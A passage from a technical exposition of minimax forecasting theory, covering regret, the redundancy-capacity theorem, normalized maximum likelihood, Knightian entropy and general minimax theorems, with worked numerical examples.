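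For the total loss, the answer depends on the number of known averages, k. With three or more, some other forecast has a lower total loss than p\* on every sufficiently long sequence that satisfies the constraints, and its advantage grows in proportion to ln n. Grünwald constructs this forecast by mixing the even-spread strategies for all possible lengths. The strategy for the correct length has a total loss about (k/2) ln n lower than that of p\*. Not knowing the length adds about ln n to the mixture's loss, which still leaves it ahead of p\* when k is at least 3.

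With one or two known averages, no forecast can beat p\* on all long sequences that satisfy the constraints. Grünwald shows that if one could, some forecast would have at least a fixed advantage over p\* whenever the observed averages match the known ones. If the outcomes follow p\*, the cumulative deviations from those averages form a random walk in one or two dimensions, which returns to zero infinitely often. By restarting this forecast at each return, a forecaster could build up an unlimited advantage over p\*. This is impossible because, when p\* is the true distribution, the probability of beating its total loss by K nats or more is at most exp(−K).

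## What changes when the forecaster minimises regret instead of loss?

A forecaster who minimises worst-case loss prepares for the highest-entropy distribution in Γ, even though much of the loss under that distribution is unavoidable. In the rain example, no forecast does better than 0.6 if that is the true chance of rain. If the chance is 0.9, the same forecast has an expected loss of 0.551, while someone who knew the chance would expect to lose only 0.325. So a forecaster may prefer to keep the expected loss close to the lowest achievable under whichever distribution holds. Regret is the difference between the two, which is the expected loss minus the entropy of the true distribution P. For log-loss, it equals the divergence KL(P‖q), where q is the forecast.

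For a fixed forecast, regret is a convex function of the true chance of rain, so it is again highest at one end of the range.

| Forecast of rain | Regret if the chance is 0.6 | Regret if the chance is 0.9 | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.020 | 0.368 | 0.368 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.226 | 0.226 |
| 0.75 | 0.054 | 0.072 | 0.072 |
| 0.761 | 0.064 | 0.064 | 0.064 |

The best forecast is now 0.761, where the two regrets are equal. The midpoint, 0.75, had a poor worst-case loss, but its worst-case regret is nearly optimal.

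### Nature chooses a prior

Call the distributions that might hold models, and suppose there are finitely many, P₁ to Pₖ. Nature chooses model Pᵢ with probability wᵢ. These probabilities form a prior, and they induce the mixture M = Σ wᵢPᵢ. Since expected loss is linear in the distribution, the average regret of a forecast q is

Σ wᵢ KL(Pᵢ‖q) = L(M, q) − Σ wᵢ H(Pᵢ).

The forecaster's choice affects only L(M, q), and by strict propriety this is lowest when q = M and nowhere else. The best reply to a prior is therefore its mixture, and the lowest average regret is

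I(w) = H(M) − Σ wᵢ H(Pᵢ).

Any forecast q other than M raises the average regret from I(w) to I(w) + KL(M‖q). I(w) is the mutual information between the model and the outcome, which is the average amount by which learning either one reduces the entropy of the other.

In the loss game, choosing a model at random was equivalent to choosing the mixture. With regret it isn't, because regret subtracts the entropy of the model Nature drew. If Nature picks one of the two bent coins at random, with 10% and 90% chances of heads, the forecast 0.5 has a regret of 0.368, since someone who knew which coin it was could do that much better. The same forecast has no regret if Nature tosses a fair coin, which is the mixture of the two. The worst case is therefore a prior over models rather than a member of Γ.

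### The redundancy-capacity theorem

With finitely many outcomes and a closed set of models, some prior has the highest mutual information, and

min over q of max over models P of KL(P‖q) = max over priors w of I(w).

The mixing proof from the loss game also works here, and it does not require the set of models to be convex. Let w\* be a prior with the highest mutual information, I\*, and let M\* be its mixture. Move a small share λ of the prior onto some model P, so that the mixture becomes M′ = (1 − λ)M\* + λP. The mutual information of the new prior is the average regret of forecasting M′. Under the old prior, every forecast has an average regret of at least I\*, so the new mutual information is at least

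(1 − λ)I\* + λ KL(P‖M′).

It is also at most I\*, so KL(P‖M′) ≤ I\*. As λ goes to zero, M′ tends to M\*, and lower semicontinuity gives KL(P‖M\*) ≤ I\*. The forecast M\* therefore has regret at most I\* under every model. No forecast has a lower worst-case regret, because every forecast's average regret under w\* is at least I\*.

Any other forecast q has a worst-case regret of at least I\* + KL(M\*‖q), so M\* is the only minimax forecast, although several priors may induce it. The regret of M\* is exactly I\* under every model with positive weight in w\*, just as the models in a worst-case mixture all give the same expected loss in the loss game.

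The theorem's name comes from coding. Redundancy is the extra code length from using a code designed for the wrong distribution. Capacity is the most information that a noisy channel can carry per use. *Minimax Filtering via Relations between Information and Estimation* (2013) describes the channel here, whose input is the model and whose output is the outcome. *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (2012) credits Csiszár with a geometric interpretation. If we treat divergence as a distance, the minimax regret is the radius of the smallest ball containing all the models, and M\* is its centre.

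Robert Gallager and Boris Ryabko proved the theorem in the 1970s, and Davisson and Leon-Garcia published a version in 1980. In *A General Minimax Result for Relative Entropy* (1996), Haussler extended it from finite sets of symbols to very general outcome spaces, where the common value may be infinite.

Merhav and Feder proved in 1995 that when the capacity is large, every code has a redundancy close to or above the capacity for all but a small share of the models, as measured by the worst-case prior. A few strange models therefore do not determine the worst case. However, the worst-case prior may give most of its weight to models that a forecaster thinks unlikely.

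### An example with two models

Suppose model A always yields outcome 1, while model B yields outcomes 1 and 2 with probability ½ each. If the forecast gives outcome 1 probability q, the regret is −ln q under A and −½ ln(4q(1 − q)) under B. Setting these equal gives q = 4(1 − q), so q = 0.8. The minimax-regret forecast is (0.8, 0.2), and its regret under both models is ln(5/4), or 0.223.

To find the prior, let b be the weight on B. The mixture gives outcome 2 probability b/2, which must be 0.2, so b = 0.4. The mutual information is then 0.500 − 0.4 × 0.693 = 0.223, as the theorem requires. *Minimax Rényi Redundancy* (Yagli, Altuğ and Verdú, 2017) works through the same example as a communication channel with capacity ln(5/4).

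For minimax loss, Γ contains all mixtures of A and B, and its highest-entropy member is B itself.

| Forecast | Loss under A | Loss under B | Regret under A | Regret under B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| (0.8, 0.2) | 0.223 | 0.916 | 0.223 | 0.223 |

The forecast (0.5, 0.5) always has a loss of ln 2, which is the lowest possible worst-case loss, but if A holds, all of that loss was avoidable. The forecast (0.8, 0.2) has a higher loss under B but a much lower one under A. It is also in Γ but is not a worst case in any sense. If outcomes followed (0.8, 0.2), its regret would be zero.

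Grünwald and Dawid extend the theorem to other losses by defining regret as the expected loss minus the model's entropy under that loss. Broadly, whenever their minimax theorems apply to the loss game, they also apply to the regret game. For a strictly proper loss, the best reply to a prior is again the prior's mixture of the models. Under the Brier score, regret is the squared distance between the model and the forecast, so the minimax forecast for A and B is halfway between them, at (0.75, 0.25). Its regret is 0.125 under both models, and the worst-case prior puts ½ on each.

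### Why worst-case priors are often discrete

Suppose the models are coins with every chance of heads from 0 to 1, and the forecaster must predict one toss. The forecast ½ has a regret of ln 2 minus the coin's entropy. The regret is largest, at ln 2, only for coins that always land the same way, so the worst-case prior gives probability ½ to a coin that always lands heads and ½ to one that always lands tails.

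For two tosses, we treat the pair of results as a single outcome. The worst-case prior gives weight 15/34 to a coin that always lands heads, 15/34 to one that always lands tails, and 4/34 to a fair coin. The resulting mixture assigns probability 8/17 to two heads, 8/17 to two tails, and 1/34 to each order of one head and one tail. The regret is ln(17/8), or 0.754, for those three coins and lower for all others. For example, it is 0.603 for a coin with a 90% chance of heads.

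A discrete worst-case prior always exists when there are finitely many outcomes. M\* is a mixture of models whose regret is exactly I\*, and by Carathéodory's theorem, any mixture of distributions over n outcomes can be written as a mixture of at most n of them. For m coin tosses, only the number of heads matters, and it has m + 1 possible values, so m + 1 coins are enough.

Mattingly, Transtrum and colleagues (2017) explain in *Maximizing the information learned from finite data selects a simple model* why a smooth prior usually cannot do equally well. Such a prior would need the regret of M\* to equal I\* over a whole interval of models. But regret is an analytic function of the coin's chance of heads, so it is either constant everywhere or reaches I\* at only finitely many points. The exceptions they note are models with an exact continuous symmetry, such as a position on a circle.

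As the number of tosses grows, the worst-case prior has more points, and they move closer together. Mattingly and colleagues find that the number of points grows roughly as the ⅔ power of the number of tosses. In the limit the weights approach Jeffreys' prior, which for a coin with chance θ of heads has density

1/(π√(θ(1 − θ))).

In general, the density of Jeffreys' prior is proportional to the square root of the Fisher information, or of its determinant when there are several parameters. Fisher information measures how quickly the distribution of the data changes as the parameter changes, so the prior gives more weight to regions where a small change in the parameter is easier to detect.

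Yagli and colleagues point out that even in the limit, the mixture under Jeffreys' prior has too high a worst-case regret, because of models at the edges of the parameter space. If a coin always lands heads, the mixture's regret exceeds the minimax value by an amount that approaches about 0.85 nats as the number of tosses grows. Xie and Barron corrected this by adding extra prior weight near the edges.

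Researchers disagree about whether a discrete prior is desirable. Mattingly and colleagues think it is, because with scarce data the prior puts its weight on simpler models and ignores parameters that the data cannot determine. Jeffreys' prior can depend heavily on such parameters. In an example from Mattingly and colleagues, a model has one measurable parameter between 0 and 1, and adding nine undetectable parameters would make Jeffreys' prior put half its weight on values of the measurable parameter above 0.93. *An analytic example of latent information prior* (2014) solves a case where an information-maximizing prior has positive weight on only four points. The paper rejects this prior for general use because it cannot produce a credible region (a range that contains the parameter with a stated probability).

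The objection matters little for forecasting, since the forecaster uses only the mixture. But the prior is hard to accept as a description of belief. With two tosses planned, it gives zero probability to every coin except a fair one, one that always lands heads and one that always lands tails. Planning a third toss would raise the fair coin's weight from 4/34 to 8/38.

### Regret on individual sequences

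We can also compare a forecaster with the best model in hindsight, without assuming that any of the models is true. The regret on an outcome x is then

ln(m(x)/q(x)),

where m(x) is the highest probability that any model gives to x. For predictions made one at a time, x is the whole sequence, and the log-losses add up. Shtarkov showed in 1987 that the minimax regret is ln S, where S = Σ m(x), and that the unique best forecast is m(x)/S. This forecast is the normalized maximum likelihood distribution, or NML.

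NML has a regret of ln S on every outcome. Any other forecast must give some outcome a lower probability than NML does, because each forecast's probabilities add up to 1. Its regret on that outcome is therefore higher than ln S, and so is its worst-case regret. *Optimal Learning of Logical Semantics from Data* (2026) uses essentially this argument for sequences of yes-or-no answers.

Strict propriety gives the same result. If outcomes follow P, the best forecast is P, and its expected regret is

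H(P) + Σ p(x) ln m(x) = ln S − KL(P‖NML).

*Sequential Probability Assignment with Contexts* (Liu, Attias and Roy, 2024) derives the left-hand side by exchanging the minimum and maximum. The right-hand side is highest only when P is NML. In this game the best worst-case forecast is again a worst-case distribution, because the amount we subtract from the loss depends only on the outcome, not on the distribution that produced it.

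In the two-model example, m is 1 for outcome 1 and ½ for outcome 2, so S = 1.5 and NML is (⅔, ⅓). The regret is 0.405, compared with 0.223 when either A or B must be true. For two tosses of an arbitrary coin, S = 1 + 1 + ¼ + ¼ = 2.5, so the regret is 0.916, compared with 0.754 when the tosses must come from such a coin.

Vituri and Feder (2026), in *Misspecified Universal Learning*, treat both games as extremes of one problem. Nature chooses a distribution from a set Φ, and the forecaster competes with the best model in a smaller set Θ. If Φ = Θ, the minimax regret is the capacity. If Φ contains every distribution, the regret is ln S, and any other Φ gives a value between the two. They review earlier work which found that, when Φ contains all distributions with independent and identically distributed outcomes, the regret is usually close to the capacity of Θ, so allowing distributions outside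 Θ usually adds little regret. For a normal distribution with an unknown mean in d dimensions, the added regret vanishes as data accumulate, while the individual-sequence regret stays d/2 nats above the capacity.

For a finite list of k models, S is at most k, because the highest of several probabilities is never more than their sum. The total regret is therefore at most ln k, however long the sequence. If the models are all possible coins, the total regret grows as ½ ln n, where n is the number of tosses. At 100 tosses the regret is 2.58 nats, while someone who knew that the coin was fair would expect a total loss of 69.3 nats.

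NML has two practical drawbacks. Computing S is often infeasible, and the forecaster must know the length of the sequence in advance. After one head, for example, NML gives a second head a probability of 0.8 if two tosses are planned, but 0.795 if three are.

### Forecasts that use side information

Forecasters often see relevant information, or context, before each prediction. Suppose each model has a cutoff for air pressure and predicts rain with certainty whenever the reading is below it. If the forecaster knows all n readings in advance and they are all different, the models produce only n + 1 patterns of rain, so S = n + 1. If Nature can choose each reading after the previous outcome, it can always pick one between the cutoffs that are still possible. Every pattern then fits some model, so S = 2ⁿ and the regret is n ln 2, which is no better than the forecaster would get by saying 50%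 every day.

Liu and colleagues proved a general formula for such problems. They describe Nature's plan as a tree that specifies the next context after every possible history. For a fixed tree, each model becomes an ordinary distribution over sequences, so the tree has its own Shtarkov sum. The minimax regret is the logarithm of the largest such sum (or of the least upper bound, if no tree achieves it).

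These sums are hard to compute for rich sets of models, so Jia, Polyanskiy and Rakhlin (2025) bound them in *On the Minimax Regret of Sequential Probability Assignment via Square-Root Entropy*. They count how many representative distributions are needed for every model to be always within α of a representative, measured by the square roots of their probabilities. Square roots, unlike logarithms, stay bounded near zero. If the logarithm of this count grows as α to the power −p, with p at most 2, the regret grows at most as n to the power p/(p + 2), apart from logarithmic factors. For yes-or-no outcomes with contexts, they also prove a nearly matching lower bound. The method fails for some models, such as renewal processes, in which events recur after independent random waiting times. Their regret grows as √n, but the logarithm of the count grows at least in proportion to n.

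Sharper results exist for particular models. In logistic regression, d parameters determine the chance of each outcome from known inputs. *Beyond Modern Asymptotics for Log-Likelihood Ratios in Logistic Regression* (2026) shows that the logarithm of the Shtarkov sum is at most of order d ln(en/d) for any inputs and parameters of any size, and that no bound of smaller order holds in the worst case.

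Liu and Roy (2026) instead restrict Nature in *Sequential Probability Assignment against Smoothed Adversaries with Unknown Base Measure*. Nature must draw each context at random from a distribution whose density is at most 1/σ times that of a fixed distribution unknown to the forecaster, and the outcomes must follow one of the models. For sets of models with limited complexity, the total regret then grows at most as √(n/σ), apart from logarithmic factors, so the regret per prediction tends to zero. Their method mixes a little of the uniform distribution into each model, the same device that removed forecasts of zero from the loss game. They also prove that, for some sets of models, not knowing the fixed distribution unavoidably increases the regret.

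### Capacity as a measure of ignorance

Capacity can also measure how much uncertainty a credal set represents beyond ordinary chance. Suppose a sender can convey a message only by choosing a member of Γ, from which Nature then draws an outcome. The receiver sees the outcome but not the choice. The "Knightian entropy" of Γ is the greatest mutual information between message and outcome that any such scheme achieves. It is zero if Γ contains a single distribution, because the sender has no choice to make, and ln n if Γ contains every distribution over n outcomes. The name refers to the economist Frank Knight, who distinguished uncertainty without known probabilities from measurable risk.

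By the redundancy-capacity theorem, Knightian entropy equals the minimax regret over Γ. It is 0.064 in the rain example. In the urn with thirty red marbles and sixty that are blue or yellow, the best scheme sends one message with an urn that has no blue marbles and the other with an urn that has no yellow ones. A blue or yellow draw identifies the message and a red draw gives no information about it, so the Knightian entropy is ⅔ ln 2, or 0.462. One proposed use is in AI safety, where the same kind of capacity would limit how much information could pass from harmful hypotheses within an AI system to the world through its predictions.

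A more common measure is the difference between the highest and lowest entropy in Γ. *Quantification of Credal Uncertainty* (2026) criticizes it for lacking an axiomatic basis and a clear meaning. Knightian entropy is never larger than this difference, because I(w) is the entropy of one member of Γ minus an average of the entropies of others. In the urn example the two measures are equal. In the rain example the difference is 0.348, more than five times the Knightian entropy, mainly because a 90% chance of rain has much lower entropy than a 60% chance, even though a single day's weather reveals little about which chance is the true one.

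## What if outcomes are infinite, losses unbounded or Sion's conditions fail?

If there are finitely many outcomes and Γ is closed and convex, the earlier proofs are complete, and the minimax forecast under log-loss is the worst-case distribution.

Things are harder when the outcome can be any whole number or any real number. The probabilities in a forecast over the whole numbers must shrink towards zero, so its losses have no upper limit. Earlier we dealt with infinite losses by mixing in a little of the uniform distribution, but the whole numbers have no uniform distribution. A closed Γ may also not be compact, and the entropies of its distributions may approach an upper limit that none of them reaches.

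Many minimax theorems do without some of Sion's conditions, mostly by relaxing convexity. This helps with some unusual losses, but log-loss on an infinite space already meets the convexity condition and fails others.

### Fan's theorem

In the 1995 survey, Simons sorts general minimax theorems into three classes. Topological theorems replace convexity with connectedness, and quantitative theorems replace it with inequalities between payoffs. Mixed theorems use connectedness for one player and inequalities for the other. As before, a maximizer picks u from U and a minimizer picks v from V. We state each theorem for a compact U, because Γ plays that role in the forecasting game. (Simons makes the minimizer's set compact instead.)

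Ky Fan proved the first quantitative theorem in 1953. Let U be a compact topological space and V any nonempty set. Let the payoff f(u, v) be a real number and upper semicontinuous in u. Suppose that for every weight a from 0 to 1

- for any u₁ and u₂, some u₃ in U satisfies f(u₃, v) ≥ a f(u₁, v) + (1 − a) f(u₂, v) for every v;
- for any v₁ and v₂, some v₃ in V satisfies f(u, v₃) ≤ a f(u, v₁) + (1 − a) f(u, v₂) for every u.

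Then

max over u of inf over v of f(u, v) = inf over v of max over u of f(u, v).

Unlike Sion's theorem, Fan's doesn't require either set to be convex. It also doesn't require a topology on V, so lower semicontinuity in v is not needed. In exchange, Fan's inequalities involve averages of payoffs, whereas Sion's quasi-convexity only compares payoffs with a fixed level. Fan's theorem doesn't allow infinite payoffs in general, because the average of +∞ and −∞ is undefined.

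In *Equivalent Results in Minimax Theory* (2002), Frenk, Kassay and Kolumbán explain the inequalities in terms of games. The inequalities mean that whenever a player randomizes among finitely many strategies, some single strategy does at least as well against every reply. They also show, using only elementary facts about compact sets, that Fan's theorem and several related theorems follow from one another and from von Neumann's theorem for finite games.

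Proper losses meet Fan's condition even when they are not quasi-convex in the forecast. The earlier rule with loss 1/√q(x) + Σ √q(y) is an example. If the first outcome happens, the forecast halfway between (0.2, 0.7, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.1, 0.7) has a higher loss than either, so the loss is not quasi-convex. For an equal weighting of these two forecasts, Fan's condition requires only that some forecast has a loss no higher than their average for every outcome. The uniform forecast meets this requirement because its loss is always 3.464, which is below that average whichever outcome happens.

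The same is true in general if the entropy H is smooth and there are finitely many outcomes. Let l(x) be the weighted average of the losses of two positive forecasts on outcome x, and let q₃ be the distribution P that minimizes

D(P) = Σ p(x) l(x) − H(P).

D is smallest at q₃, so it cannot fall as we move from q₃ towards certainty of any outcome x. Its slope in that direction is l(x) − D(q₃) minus the loss of q₃ on x. Since this slope is at least zero, q₃ loses at most l(x) − D(q₃) on x. By propriety, D is never negative, so this loss is at most l(x). For log-loss, q₃ is the rescaled geometric mean we used earlier to combine two experts' forecasts.

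Heinz König weakened Fan's inequalities in 1968 by showing that the single weight a = ½ is enough, and Simons proved the same result in 1971. In 1990 Simons replaced averages with a weaker condition. For the minimizer's side, it requires that for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that, for any v₁ and v₂, some v₃ has a payoff that is never higher than the larger of their two payoffs, and is at least δ below the larger wherever the two differ by ε or more. Without the δ requirement, any payoff function would satisfy the condition, because v₃ could be v₁.

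### Connectedness instead of convexity

In 1959 Wu Wen-Tsün published the first minimax theorem that replaced every convexity condition with connectedness. According to Simons, the paper did not circulate widely in the West. Wu assumed that the payoff was continuous in each variable. In 1974 Hoang Tuy removed this and other restrictions and obtained a theorem that includes both Wu's and Sion's as special cases.

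A later theorem of this kind is simpler to state. Greco and Horvath (2002), in *A Topological Minimax Theorem*, assume that U is compact and that U or V is connected. The payoff may be any real number, +∞ or −∞, and it is upper semicontinuous in u and lower semicontinuous in v. Suppose that for every real number c

- for any finite list of v's, the u's with f(u, v) > c for every v on the list form a connected set;
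- for any collection of u's, finite or infinite, the v's with f(u, v) < c for every u in the collection form a connected set.

(The empty set counts as connected.) Then the max-min equals the min-max. Sion's theorem follows because quasi-concavity and quasi-convexity make all these sets convex, and therefore connected. A continuous relabelling of the strategies also preserves connectedness, but it may not preserve convexity. For example, if the points on a straight line segment are relabelled as points on a semicircle, the set of strategies is still connected but no longer convex.

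The two conditions treat the players differently, and König found an example where the max-min and min-max differ when both conditions cover only finite collections. Oettli and Schläger describe it in *A Unifying Minimax Theorem*. In an infinite-dimensional space, the maximizer picks a vector of length at most 1, the minimizer picks one of length at least 1, and the payoff is their inner product. If the minimizer moves second, the maximizer can do no better than pick the zero vector, so the max-min is 0. If the maximizer moves second, she can always get at least 1, so the min-max is 1. This happens even though the maximizer's set is compact in a suitable topology and all the sets that come from finite collections are connected.

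Greco and Horvath's theorem allows infinite payoffs, but it does not cover log-loss with forecasts that assign an outcome probability zero, because the expected loss of such a forecast is not upper semicontinuous in P. They give examples showing that a minimax theorem of this type can fail if the payoff is not semicontinuous on the compact side.

### Simons' flexible theorem

Frode Terkelsen proved the first mixed theorem in 1972, with a condition on averages for one player and on connectedness for the other. In 1990 Jürgen Kindler noticed that the quantitative conditions imply something like connectedness, even though it isn't part of their statement. Simons used a version of this idea in *A Flexible Minimax Theorem* (1994) to derive theorems in all three classes.

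A set S joins two sets A and B if it lies inside their union and meets both. A family of sets is pseudoconnected if any two members that are joined by a third member overlap. Every family of closed connected sets is pseudoconnected, because a connected set cannot be split into two disjoint, nonempty closed pieces.

Let the payoff be real-valued. For a number β, let D(v) be the set of u with f(u, v) ≥ β. For a finite list W of v's, let D(W) be the part that their sets have in common, or all of U if the list is empty. Suppose that for values of β as close as we like to the min-max from below, and for every W,

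- each D(v) is closed and compact;
- the sets D(v) ∩ D(W), one for each v in V, form a pseudoconnected family;
- for any v₀ and v₁, there is a v such that D(v) ∩ D(W) joins D(v₀) and D(v₁).

Then the max-min equals the min-max.

To prove this, take any finite list of v's, and call two of them v₀ and v₁ and the rest W. By the third condition, some D(v) ∩ D(W) joins D(v₀) and D(v₁), so it also joins D(v₀) ∩ D(W) and D(v₁) ∩ D(W). These two sets therefore overlap, so all the sets D on the list share a point. By compactness, the sets D(v) for all v in V also share a point. At this common point the payoff is at least β whatever the minimizer does, so the max-min is at least β. Since β can be arbitrarily close to the min-max, the max-min and min-max are equal.

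In the forecasting game, the common point is a distribution against which every forecast loses at least β, so its entropy is at least β. The two bent coins from earlier show what goes wrong without pseudoconnectedness. At β = 0.5, the sets for the forecasts 0.3 and 0.7 don't overlap, although the set for the forecast 0.5 joins them.

Simons' theorem replaces Sion's convexity assumptions with the second and third conditions. Simons remarks in the survey that the proof is not deep and that the real work is checking these conditions in each case. The flexible theorem and the condition with ε and δ are Simons' own. Oettli and Schläger later combined two conditions for one player with eight for the other in a single theorem that also allows infinite payoffs, though the conditions that involve arithmetic still need finite values.

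Fan also proved a theorem about two payoffs, in 1964. Let U and V be compact convex subsets of topological vector spaces. Suppose that g(u, v) ≤ f(u, v) everywhere, that f is upper semicontinuous in u and quasi-convex in v, and that g is quasi-concave in u and lower semicontinuous in v. Then

inf over v of sup over u of g(u, v) ≤ max over u of inf over v of f(u, v).

If f and g are the same payoff, this gives Sion's theorem for compact sets. (Fon-Che Liu later observed that the player who doesn't need a compact set in Sion's theorem doesn't need one here either.) The two-payoff theorem is useful for payoffs that meet the conditions only approximately. If f is never more than 0.01 above g, the min-max of f is at most 0.01 above its max-min, even if f is not quasi-concave in u.

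### Compactness when there are infinitely many outcomes

All these theorems with a compact U require that, for any given level, the points of U where the payoff is at least that level form a closed set. This condition is the one that causes difficulty for log-loss with infinitely many outcomes.

We need a notion of convergence to say whether a set of distributions is compact. A sequence of distributions Pₙ converges weakly to P if the average of every bounded continuous function under Pₙ tends to its average under P. For example, the distribution that always yields 1/n converges weakly to the one that always yields 0, although the total variation distance between them is 1 for every n.

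A set of distributions is tight if, for every ε > 0, a single compact set of outcomes has probability above 1 − ε under every member. The set of all distributions over the whole numbers is not tight, because a member can put all its probability on one arbitrarily large number. The distributions over 0, 1, 2, … with mean at most 1 form a tight set, because each gives outcomes of k or more a total probability of at most 1/k. By Prohorov's theorem, a set that is tight and closed under weak convergence is compact.

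Let Γ be this set of distributions with mean at most 1. It is convex, tight and weakly closed, so it is weakly compact. But the expected loss may not be upper semicontinuous in P. Suppose the forecast gives outcome x probability (1/2)^(x+1), so its loss is (x + 1) ln 2. Let Pₙ give probability 1/n to the outcome n and the rest to 0. Each Pₙ has mean 1, so the forecast's expected loss is 2 ln 2, or about 1.386. As n grows, Pₙ converges weakly to the distribution that always yields 0, under which the expected loss is only ln 2, or about 0.693.

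For this Γ we can still repair the proof by mixing in a little of a distribution r with r(x) proportional to 1/(x + 1)², instead of the uniform distribution. Every loss then grows at most like 2 ln(x + 1). Because the means are bounded, very large outcomes contribute almost nothing to the expected loss. The expected loss is therefore continuous in P, and Sion's theorem applies. The extra loss from mixing is again at most −ln(1 − ε), where ε is the share of r. But the choice of r depends on Γ, and for some sets no r works.

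The forecast above is both the minimax forecast and the worst-case distribution for this Γ, even though its loss on single outcomes has no upper limit. It has mean 1, so it belongs to Γ, and its entropy is 1.386. Its expected loss under a distribution with mean m is (m + 1) ln 2, which is at most 1.386 when m is at most 1.

### Grünwald and Dawid's theorems

Of the four minimax theorems that Grünwald and Dawid prove for general outcome spaces, Theorem 6.1 is closest to Sion's. It assumes that Γ is convex, weakly closed and tight, and that the loss of each forecast is bounded above and upper semicontinuous in the outcome. The max-min then equals the min-max, and some member of Γ has the highest entropy. Semicontinuity is automatic when the outcomes are whole numbers, because every function on the whole numbers is continuous. The Brier score meets the boundedness condition because it never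 exceeds 2, but log-loss does not.

The other three theorems allow unbounded losses, and they use entropy instead of compactness to find a saddle point. Theorem 6.2 assumes that Γ is convex, that some P\* in Γ has the highest entropy, that this entropy is finite, and that there is a best reply to P\*. For each P in Γ, it must also be possible to extend the line from P to P\* slightly beyond P\*, even if the extension lies outside Γ, and the entropy along this line must be differentiable at P\*.

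The proof is a version of the tangent argument. Along the line from P\* to P, the expected loss of the best reply is linear, never falls below the entropy and equals it at P\*, so it is the tangent to the entropy there. P\* has the highest entropy in Γ, so the entropy does not rise from P\* towards P. The tangent therefore does not rise either, and the best reply has an expected loss of at most H(P\*) against P. In the rain example, the entropy has a slope of −0.405 at a 60% chance of rain. Following the tangent to 90% gives 0.673 − 0.3 × 0.405 = 0.551, which is the expected loss of the forecast 0.6 when the chance of rain is 90%.

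For zero-one loss, the theorem can fail to apply because the entropy has a kink at P\*. For log-loss on an infinite space, the difficulty can be extending the line beyond P\*, which requires subtracting a small multiple of P from P\* without making any probability negative. This is impossible if p(x)/p\*(x) is unbounded. Under the bound on the mean, p\*(x) halves at each step, so the theorem does not apply if Γ contains a distribution whose probabilities fall like 1/x³.

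Theorem 6.3 doesn't need the extension. It assumes that Γ is convex, that every member has a best reply and a finite entropy, and that some member P\* has the highest entropy. It also assumes a form of semicontinuity in the forecast. Suppose that members Qₙ of Γ converge weakly to Q and their entropies are bounded below. Then Q must have a best reply whose loss against each P in Γ is at most the lower limit of the losses against P of the best replies to the Qₙ. Under these conditions, P\* and a best reply to it form a saddle point, even if Γ is neither closed nor tight.

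The proof uses the earlier mixing argument for log-loss. We mix a small share λ of some P into P\*, take a best reply to the mixture, and let λ go to zero. At each step, the reply loses no more against P than against P\*. The table shows this for the rain example, where P\* is a 60% chance of rain and P is a 90% chance.

| Share λ of P | Best reply to the mixture | Loss under P | Loss under P\* |
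|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.325 | 0.984 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.398 | 0.727 |
| 0.1 | 0.63 | 0.515 | 0.675 |
| 0.01 | 0.603 | 0.548 | 0.673 |
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.551 | 0.673 |

As λ shrinks, the loss under P\* falls to H(P\*), while the loss under P rises but never exceeds the loss under P\*. Grünwald and Dawid prove both trends in general. The semicontinuity condition then ensures that the loss under P doesn't jump up when λ reaches zero.

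Their Proposition A.1 shows that log-loss meets the semicontinuity condition in two settings. In one, the outcomes form a countable set, such as the whole numbers, and the distributions have finite entropy. If forecasts qₙ converge weakly to q in this setting, the probability of each outcome converges. The expected loss is then a sum of nonnegative terms that each converge, and by Fatou's lemma the sum can drop in the limit but can't jump up.

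In the other setting, forecasts are densities relative to a fixed probability distribution μ. The entropy of P is then −KL(P‖μ), which is zero for μ itself and negative for every other distribution. The proof here uses Edward Posner's theorem that KL divergence is lower semicontinuous under weak convergence. Ordinary densities on the real line don't fit this setting directly, because they are relative to length, which is not a probability distribution on the whole line.

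### When no distribution reaches the highest entropy

Let H\* be the least upper bound of the entropies in Γ. If H\* is infinite, as it is when Γ contains every distribution over the whole numbers, every forecast has an infinite worst-case loss, so all forecasts tie under the minimax criterion. We therefore suppose that H\* is finite but no distribution in Γ has entropy H\*.

Theorem 6.4 covers this case. It assumes the conditions of Theorem 6.3, except that H\* need not be attained, and also assumes that Γ is tight. The max-min and the min-max then both equal H\*, and some forecast achieves the min-max.

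For log-loss in the two settings of Proposition A.1, even tightness is unnecessary. If two members of Γ have entropies within ε of H\*, the total variation distance between them is at most √(2ε). To see this, note that their even mixture is also in Γ, so its entropy is at most H\*. The mixture's entropy exceeds the average of the two members' entropies by the average of their divergences from the mixture, so that average is at most ε, and the bound follows from Pinsker's inequality. For instance, if the entropies are within 0.0002 of H\*, the two members' probabilities for any event differ by at most 0.02. A sequence of members whose entropies tend to H\* must therefore converge, and we call its limit q\*.

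To show that q\* is minimax, we take members Qₙ with entropies within 1/n of H\* and mix a share 1/√n of any P into each. By the mixing argument, the best reply to this mixture loses at most H\* + 1/√n against P. The share must vanish more slowly than the entropy gap because the bound contains the gap divided by the share. As n grows, the mixtures converge to q\*, and by semicontinuity q\* loses at most H\* against P.

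A large part of the coincidence survives. Any minimax forecast q satisfies

H(Qₙ) + KL(Qₙ‖q) = L(Qₙ, q) ≤ H\*,

so KL(Qₙ‖q) tends to zero and q has to be the limit q\*. The minimax forecast is therefore still unique, and distributions in Γ whose entropy is nearly the highest possible are all close to it. But q\* may lie outside Γ, and its own entropy may be lower than H\*.

Enlarging Γ by adding all its weak limits can make things worse, as Grünwald and Dawid's Example A.1 shows. Let Γ contain every density on the real line with mean 0 and variance 1. It then includes equal mixtures of two narrow normal distributions, one centred near 1 and the other near −1. If both normals have standard deviation s, the entropy of the mixture is about 2.112 + ln s, so it is −0.190 for s = 0.1 and −4.796 for s = 0.001. As s goes to zero, the mixtures converge weakly to the distribution that gives 1 and −1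 probability ½ each, whose entropy is −∞.

No forecast is a best reply to this two-point distribution. A forecaster who spreads the density evenly over two intervals of width w, around 1 and −1, has a loss of ln(2w) and can always lower it by narrowing the intervals. The enlarged set therefore violates the conditions of Theorem 6.3.

The original Γ causes no difficulty. Forecasting the standard normal density gives a loss of ½ ln(2π) + x²/2 at outcome x, and the expected loss is 1.419 under every distribution in Γ. Since the standard normal distribution belongs to Γ, it is both the worst-case distribution and the minimax forecast.

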